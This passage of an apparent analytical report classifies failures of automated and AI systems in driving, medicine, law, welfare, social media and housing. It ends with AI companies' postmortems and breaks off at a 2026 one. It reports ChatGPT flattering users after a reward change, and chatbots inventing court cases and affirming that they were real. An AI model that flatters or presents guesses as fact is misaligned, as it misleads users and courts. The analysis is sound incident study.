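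It is unclear whether the incidents that led to the pause were competence failures or objective failures. The car on Interstate 280 may have mistaken the patrol vehicles for slow traffic, or it may have recognised the roadblock and given too much weight to making progress. The earlier remedy was meant to correct both recognition and priorities, so its failure does not favour either explanation. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars but was still working on a fix at the end of November. The DMV has asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones, which would cover both possibilities.

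A second recall in November, for how the cars respond to people directing traffic, is easier to interpret. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. A car that retained the officer's last instruction would probably have avoided the crash, so this looks like a competence failure and is graded "potential". The Uber and Cruise cars also lost track of a person they had already detected. Better detection alone would not have fixed this weakness, because the software also had to retain what it had detected.

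### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Medical researchers can test a prediction by comparing it with what later happens to the patient. Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a widely used model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

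"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

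The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

This looks like a clear competence failure. Hospitals wanted to know which patients had or would soon develop sepsis, and the model was poor at identifying them. A better predictor would have missed fewer patients and raised fewer false alarms. The study measured prediction quality, not the injuries that followed, so it is better evidence about the model than about any particular incident.

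*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) counted only the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. On those predictions, the model performed at about the level of chance. It may have learned to detect doctors' existing suspicions, which are a good proxy for sepsis. If so, detecting them more accurately would still have produced warnings too late to be useful, and part of the failure would lie in the learned goal. "Competence failure" remains the best single label, but the grade should be "potential".

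### A health score that predicted cost

The clearest objective failure in medicine comes from a system that did its specified task well. Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*.

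The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, because sicker people usually cost more and billing records are easy to obtain. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in annual medical costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

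The software did not use race as an input, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, because the patients' actual costs contained the same gap. The case is therefore an objective failure, graded "known".

An experiment supports that label. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data but gave them different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the software's developer on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Neither change in target required a more powerful model.

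The label depends on whose goal counts. If an insurer had only wanted to identify expensive patients, the score would have met its goal, and the unequal access to help would be an integration harm. The hospital in the study used the score to allocate care, so for the hospital the unequal access was an objective failure.

### What device reports can detect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that involve medical devices. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched for reports about 823 devices that use AI or machine learning and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products, including a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for nearly all of these reports.

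This is too narrow a sample to estimate the mix of failures in medicine. Most of the reports concern malfunctions, which may have nothing to do with a device's AI. Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system was built for faults in individual devices and is poorly suited to AI problems that appear only across many patients, such as a model becoming less accurate as the population changes.

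The same limitation would hide many objective failures. No one could have seen from a single patient's record that the care-management score measured the wrong thing, because each cost prediction could be accurate. The researchers found the problem only by comparing large groups. A low number of objective failures in device reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### Why chatbots invent court cases

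In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. The brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had gotten them from ChatGPT, and when he asked it whether they were real, it replied that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Many similar cases followed. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the *AI Hallucination Cases* database, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had more than 500 cases, and he was adding several a day. The database includes only filings in which a judge or an opponent noticed the problem and a court mentioned it, so it does not measure how often chatbots invent citations. Its cases are consistent with the workplace study's finding that made-up references dominated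 incidents in legal work.

#### The case for a competence failure

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents wants real ones, and a chatbot with enough knowledge of case law would supply them. On this view, the chatbot invents a decision because it lacks knowledge of a suitable one, and more knowledge would prevent almost all of the harm.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect such gaps. A model can learn a general pattern, such as the format of a legal citation, from millions of examples, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, from a pattern. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at the first stage of training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The names and page numbers of obscure court decisions are arbitrary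 in much the same way.

Giving a model access to a legal database should reduce errors but does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that looked up documents before answering. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Many of these answers cited real cases but misdescribed them. Newer tools may do better.

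#### The case for an objective failure

A lack of knowledge explains why a chatbot cannot name a real case, but not why it names a false one instead of admitting it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward guessing. Most tests used to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right gains by answering.

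They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and penalising wrong answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 50% sure would lose an average of 1 point by guessing, so it should decline to answer.

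Alongside the paper, OpenAI published results for two of its older models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking based only on correct answers would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

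If training rewards guessing, a model better at earning the reward would know more facts but still guess at the rest. Only some of the harm would disappear, so this would be a mixed failure under the working test.

#### What would separate the two

Three experiments could help with a particular invented citation. All of them require access to the version of the model that produced it.

- An investigator could ask the same question many times. If the model names a different case each time, it is probably guessing. If it repeats the same false case, it may have learned something wrong.
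- The investigator could add an instruction that a false citation is much worse than none. If the model then admits that it knows no suitable case, it was able to hold back, which points to an objective failure.
- The investigator could give the model a reliable legal database. If it then finds a real case, missing knowledge contributed to the original error.

If the second and third experiments both succeeded, the failure would be mixed. The second is not conclusive on its own, since a clearer instruction might also help a model that had misunderstood what the lawyer wanted.

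"Mixed failure, potential" is the best label for invented citations as a group. The statistical argument that gaps in knowledge contribute to them is strong, and the comparison between the two OpenAI models suggests that a system's tendency to guess can vary independently of its knowledge. Most individual cases are undetermined, because a court usually sees the false citation and the lawyer's explanation but not the model's training or its other possible answers. The lawyer's failure to look up the case belongs in the separate field for organisational causes.

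### How easily people can check success

In all three sectors, the failures that investigators found depended on what they could compare with the system's output.

| System | Most likely label | What revealed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Competence, known | A crash, followed by analysis of the logs |
| Waymo's cars near school buses | Mixed, potential | Traffic citations and the company's own monitoring |
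| Epic's sepsis model | Competence, potential | Comparison with later diagnoses |
| Care-management score | Objective, known | Comparison with a measure of health that the software did not predict |
| Chatbots that invent citations | Mixed, potential | A search for the cited case |

Checking a system against its specified objective can reveal a competence failure, but usually not an objective failure. Epic's model did badly when researchers compared its predictions with actual cases of sepsis. The care-management score would have passed the equivalent test, because it predicted cost well. To discover its failure, someone had to suspect that cost was the wrong target and find another measure of need.

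A car crash is immediate evidence of failure, whatever objective the software was given. Medical and welfare systems often have no such event, so a bad objective can last for years. In law, anyone can look up a citation within minutes, but invented cases still reach the courts because lawyers do not always check.

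## Which failures appear in welfare, social media and property markets?

In welfare, social media and housing, the people who run an automated system and the people it affects often want different things, whereas a robotaxi company and a pedestrian both want the car to stop in time. A welfare agency may want to recover money while a claimant wants a correct decision, and a landlord wants a higher rent than the tenant does.

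Inquiries, courts and journalists have obtained internal documents about several of these systems. The documents often show exactly what a system was set to do, so the main uncertainty is whether the people responsible wanted it to do that.

### Robodebt's averages

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

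Many of the debts came from income averaging, in which the government spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. An expert who had advised the commission explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that this method assumed stable earnings all year, which is often untrue of people without standard full-time jobs. It is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year start at different times.

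Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore attributes A$13,000 of income to the months when the student earned nothing, so the student appears to owe money for benefits that were correctly paid.

The arithmetic in this example is correct. Software that averaged incomes faster or more precisely would have produced the same false debts, or more of them. Robodebt was an objective failure because its stated purpose was to recover overpayments, and these debts were not overpayments. The evidence is strong enough to grade the label "known". The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the government used it, did not produce accurate results. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, in a preface reprinted in the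 Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

Ministers may have cared more about saving money than about accuracy, since they had proposed the scheme as a budget measure, but it failed by that standard too. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's verdict that it was a costly failure "in both human and economic terms". A more efficient version would have raised more debts that the government had no legal right to collect.

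The label does little to explain why the scheme lasted so long. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted for almost three more years. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also called the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. An official who had asked for a student's payslips might have noticed that the income came from the wrong half of the year.

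### How often was Michigan's fraud system wrong?

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed them. Its reviews produced several error rates, which cover different groups of cases.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
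|---|---|---|
| First partial review, December 2016 | 22,427 that the computer decided | 93% |
| Interim review, May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Full review, August 2017 | 40,195 that the computer decided | 85% |
| Full review, August 2017 | 22,589 that the computer referred to an investigator | 44% |

The 93% figure is the best known. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it alongside a total of 53,633 fraud cases, but the Associated Press (2017) made clear that the reviewers had examined fewer than half of them. The 85% figure, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is a better estimate for the computer's own decisions because it covers far more of them. Together, the two groups in the full review had about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. These figures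 exclude another 4,955 cases that went through appeals.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may often have correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud.

#### The rule and its execution

MiDAS could not have been right about intentions except by luck. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a lawsuit against two of the state's contractors, describes how it worked:

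1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed.
2. If it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the system's rules required a finding of intentional fraud.
4. If they replied, certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
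5. MiDAS sent a demand for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not pay or appeal, it started to seize tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in 2014, and she did not reply. A year later, the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails, which might have been careless but was poor evidence of fraud.

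The agency wrote the rules. Its consultants, CSG, had suggested that it warn claimants that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, and that it have an examiner review the system's recommendations. The agency's new questionnaire left out the warning. A program that followed the agency's rules more faithfully would have made the same accusations against people who never saw their mail. This part of the harm was an objective failure, because not replying was a bad proxy for intent to deceive.

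Another fault, similar to Robodebt's, was that the agency spread earnings over time when it had no better information, as CSG had advised. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in its interim review to averaging wages over a quarter. This averaging could make someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have done both at once.

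But MiDAS also had trouble carrying out its rules. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in how the system imported data, so it often accused people without having all the information it needed. Correct data would have prevented some of the accusations, which makes the data fault a competence failure.

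The best label for MiDAS as a whole is "mixed failure, potential", because the rules certainly caused much of the harm but the share that came from missing data is unknown. Staff could use the same rules as the computer, and the agency still had to reverse 44% of the cases that an investigator had handled. Adding a person may therefore have helped without correcting the bad rules. The reversal rates with and without an investigator are not fully comparable, because the cases referred to investigators may have differed from those the computer decided alone.

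### Do simple programs belong in AI databases?

Judge David Lawson, who wrote the *Cahoo* ruling, described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS applied fixed rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was ordinary division. Neither method learns from data, but the AI Incident Database still holds a press report about MiDAS.

Such systems are worth including because a person falsely accused of fraud has the same problem whether the accusation comes from a neural network or a list of rules, and officials can trust the output of either too much. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission warned that future programmes with more complex AI could have even more disastrous effects, because AI can work at greater speed and scale and is harder to understand.

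Including simple rule-based programs makes counts of competence and objective failures harder to interpret. These programs nearly always do what their rules require, so when one causes harm, the rules are usually at fault. A database with many of them would have a high share of objective failures, but we could infer little from that about systems that learn. If older entries were mostly about fixed rules and newer ones were mostly about chatbots, objective failures could also appear to decline only because the technology had changed.

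The best solution is to keep these incidents but record whether each system learned from data, so that researchers can count them separately. MiDAS and Robodebt would still be useful as unusually clear examples of harm from a badly chosen rule.

### Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the personalised stream users see when they open the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to strengthen bonds between friends and family and improve people's well-being. The Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what followed.

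Facebook could not measure well-being directly, so it used a proxy called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each interaction with a post earned points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or a confirmed response to an event | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people knew each other. The formula did not distinguish between a kind comment and an insult. One BuzzFeed article, about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. If one in ten of those comments counted as significant, they would have been worth 48,000 points before multipliers, the same as 48,000 likes.

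#### What Facebook's researchers found

The change had some of the intended effects. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The change also slowed a decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded. Political parties also adapted to the new ranking, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative as a result.

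Some of this evidence is weak. The Polish figure is a political party's estimate of its own behaviour. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the formula rewarded divisive content, but he also wanted more traffic for his company. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed.

A test that Facebook ran is more convincing. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. When Facebook reduced that part's weight for political and health posts, false content spread less. This did not require more accurate predictions. A more accurate version of the old formula would have been better at finding posts that started arguments. The 2018 change was an objective failure when judged by the aim of improving well-being.

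#### Did Facebook get what it wanted?

The company also wanted to increase engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and its staff worried that people would eventually leave. The new ranking did reasonably well at this, and for a company that cared only about engagement, the angry posts would be an integration harm.

Evidence that engagement mattered more grew stronger over time. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook reduce downstream MSI more broadly. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He protected the measure even though he had already seen evidence that it could conflict with the original aim.

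The right label may therefore depend on the date. In 2018, Facebook could plausibly have believed that more comments would make people happier, and "objective failure, potential" fits the evidence. If its leaders later understood the harm and accepted it for the sake of engagement, the same software behavior would count as an integration harm. This makes the categories hard to apply to long-running systems. A company should not be able to improve its record by accepting a harm it once wanted to avoid, so an incident record should include both the original aim and what the company knew later.

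### Newer evidence on ranking for engagement

Facebook's internal research concerned its own formula, but *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the general idea in a controlled experiment. Participants received personalised lists of news and could click on articles or highlight them. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, content consumed by people with more extreme views became more popular. The paper interprets Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in both weights, so the result fits the company's experience. However, an experimental list of news is much simpler than Facebook's feed.

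*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged to suit their own preferences with feeds that maximised engagement. The feeds people had arranged resembled the engagement-maximising feeds even less than randomly ordered feeds did. The difference was largest near the top, where readers are most likely to look.

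For this group, ranking by engagement matched users' stated preferences less closely than a random order did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of those preferences, it should have done better than random. The result supports treating engagement ranking as an objective failure when a company's goal is to give users what they say they want. However, stated preferences are also imperfect, since people may describe the news they think they should read, and the study covered only young adults choosing from a limited pool of articles.

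Courts have recently ruled against Facebook's parent company, Meta, but mostly on other grounds. A Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame for social media addiction among young users, and the company appealed in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had hidden the extent of its apps' harm to mental health and returned a $375 million verdict. A judge added $567 million in August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

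The New Mexico judge likened Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A factory can pollute while making exactly what its owner wants, so the comparison fits an integration harm better than an objective failure. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reported that the judge did not order Meta to change its algorithms, partly because of free-speech concerns, and that Meta planned to appeal. These cases support the claim that the platforms harmed children, but they do not isolate the effect of ranking posts by engagement.

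### Zillow's forecasts

The American property company Zillow used price forecasts to buy homes from their owners, intending to resell them quickly at a profit. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

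Forecasting errors are especially expensive for a buyer, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000. A company's software values five at $320,000 and five at $280,000, so its average forecast is right. If the company offers those prices, owners who know what their homes are worth will accept only the high offers. The company buys five houses and loses $20,000 on each, or $100,000 in total.

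If the errors were half as large, the loss would be $50,000. Better forecasting would have reduced the harm, so Zillow's case looks like a competence failure. But the company's explanation is not conclusive, because its managers might also have avoided losses by bidding less or buying fewer homes. "Competence failure, potential" is a suitable label.

Zillow clearly wanted to make money on the houses it bought, but it lost money. The company, which had chosen the system, bore most of the direct financial harm, while some sellers received more than their homes were worth.

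### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that its software let competing landlords coordinate their prices. The government estimated that RealPage had about 80% of the market for this kind of software.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's newest system, AI Revenue Management, uses one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat and two to predict whether existing tenants will renew their leases. It estimates supply and demand at a property from these predictions, then recommends a rent. Both this system and an older product, YieldStar, drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

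The software also had "guardrails", rules that could override a recommendation. According to the government, these tended to push rents higher than in a competitive market. Another feature could accept recommended prices automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords followed the recommendations.

#### Success for landlords, harm to tenants

According to the Justice Department, RealPage's software did what its users wanted. The department quoted RealPage describing its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A RealPage executive told a landlord that data on competitors could help identify when to raise rent by $50 instead of $10.

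If these allegations are true, there was no competence failure. A model that better predicted which tenants would renew could have helped landlords charge even more. There was also no objective failure for RealPage or its customers, because the software was designed to raise revenue, as they wanted. The harm to tenants would be an integration harm, or misuse if the landlords deliberately used the software to avoid competing with one another.

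The RealPage case is an objective failure only if the software is judged by the public's goal. Competition law exists partly to protect tenants from coordinated prices, so a system that serves the public should not raise rents by coordinating them. By that standard, RealPage's software achieved the wrong objective. But neither RealPage nor the landlords set out to serve the public's goal, so an incident record should not use that standard.

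How landlords used the software also mattered. A landlord that sets rents from its own records is making an independent business decision, but the same sort of calculation can weaken competition across a city when many competitors use confidential data about one another. An investigator who inspected only one recommendation might find no error in it.

#### How the litigation ended

The federal government and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in a decision that Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May 2026. The main terms changed the software's inputs and rules:

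- RealPage may not generally use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent.
- It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Limits on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose them individually.
- A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, which the government can extend.

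None of these remedies is meant to make the predictions more accurate. That is consistent with the software's purpose and design having caused the harm. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's own case was continuing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argued that the federal settlement did not end their claims.

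Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in that case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settlement fund was $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies denied all the allegations, and the court did not decide who was right. The government's description of the software is detailed and includes internal statements, but it has not been tested at trial, so any label for RealPage should be graded "potential".

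### How these sectors compare with driving, medicine and law

People could easily agree on the goal for most of the systems in driving, medicine and law. Cars should not hit people, and the court cases that lawyers cite should be real. Investigators mainly disagreed or were uncertain about what the software had detected or what information it had. The care-management score, which predicted cost instead of need, was an exception because hospitals and insurers could want different things from it.

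In these cases, the software's rules are often clearer than its owner's purpose. The table shows how much each label depends on the assumed goal.

| System | Goal assumed | Label under that goal | Label under a rival goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recover money that people owed | Objective, known | Objective, if the goal was to save money |
| MiDAS | Identify deliberate fraud | Mixed, potential | Integration harm, if the agency only wanted more fraud findings |
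| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Improve users' well-being | Objective, potential | Integration harm, if the goal was engagement |
| Zillow's home buying | Buy homes at a profit | Competence, potential | No obvious rival goal |
| RealPage | Raise landlords' revenue | Integration harm or misuse, potential | Objective, if the goal was competitive rents |

A handful of investigated cases cannot establish that driving has mostly competence failures and welfare has mostly objective failures. Even if three incidents were drawn at random from a sector and all three were objective failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of objective failures would run from about 29% to 100%. These cases were also not a random sample. They are famous because they caused a scandal, a lawsuit or a large loss, and they appear here partly because they are well documented.

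There is also no obvious unit to count. An analyst could count Robodebt as one incident, which would give it the same weight as Zillow's failed business, or as more than 400,000, one for each person, which would make it outweigh every crash and invented citation in this comparison.

The way incidents are investigated also affects the mix of failures that appears in the records. The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard from 115 witnesses, which gave it plenty of evidence about what officials wanted. Waymo could leave the cause of a defect blank on its recall forms. Even if welfare and driving had the same mix of failures, an analyst using these records would find more objective failures in welfare and more undetermined cases in driving.

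## What do AI companies' own postmortems of chatbots show?

An AI company that investigates its own chatbot already holds the evidence, including the training rewards, the chatbot's instructions and the server logs, whereas the Robodebt commission had to compel the Australian government to hand over its documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published explanations based on such evidence, and most are specific enough to apply the working test to.

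### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training, which works roughly like this:

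1. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, and the model writes responses.
2. Several reward signals rate each response. They cover such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.
3. The ratings count towards the reward according to their relative weights.
4. Training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

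The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' feedback gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on feedback, the total rewards are:

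candid: (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × 0.4 = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the candid answer when *w* is below 0.375 and the flattering answer when *w* is above it, even though neither signal's scores for the two answers change. OpenAI did not disclose the weights it used.

#### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

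OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. But this trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings, just as the care-management score would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost.

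Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their concerns because its measurements were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

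By the working test, this was an objective failure. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the intended goal is on record, and a model better at earning the new reward would have flattered users at least as much. This classification is graded "known". The contribution of the thumbs data alone is graded only "potential", because OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and suspected that changes to memory and newer training data also contributed.

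### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Users of Anthropic's Claude models also complained about worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced these complaints to a different cause, three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Dates | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak |
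| Wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| Compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for extremely long ones. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. The 16% figure is for the worst hour only, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average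 suggests.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious errors appeared in code.

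The third fault was harder to find. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. But a fault in the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the method drop the most probable token. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault in December 2024 with a patch for a related problem. In August its engineers removed the patch because they believed they had solved that problem. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

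All three were competence failures, and the grade is "known". Anthropic wanted users to get the same quality from every type of server, and servers that correctly provided it would have prevented almost all of the harm. Nothing in the account suggests that the models had the wrong goal. The approximate method was also a competence failure because it did not work as intended, though it might look like a bad trade of quality for speed, which would be a fault in the objective.

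These plain faults still took weeks to diagnose. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so investigators inside a company can lack some of the same evidence as those outside it.

### Different kinds of failure in one postmortem

The most detailed comparable postmortem from 2026 is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April. It attributed about a month of complaints to three more changes, which this time were not all of the same kind.

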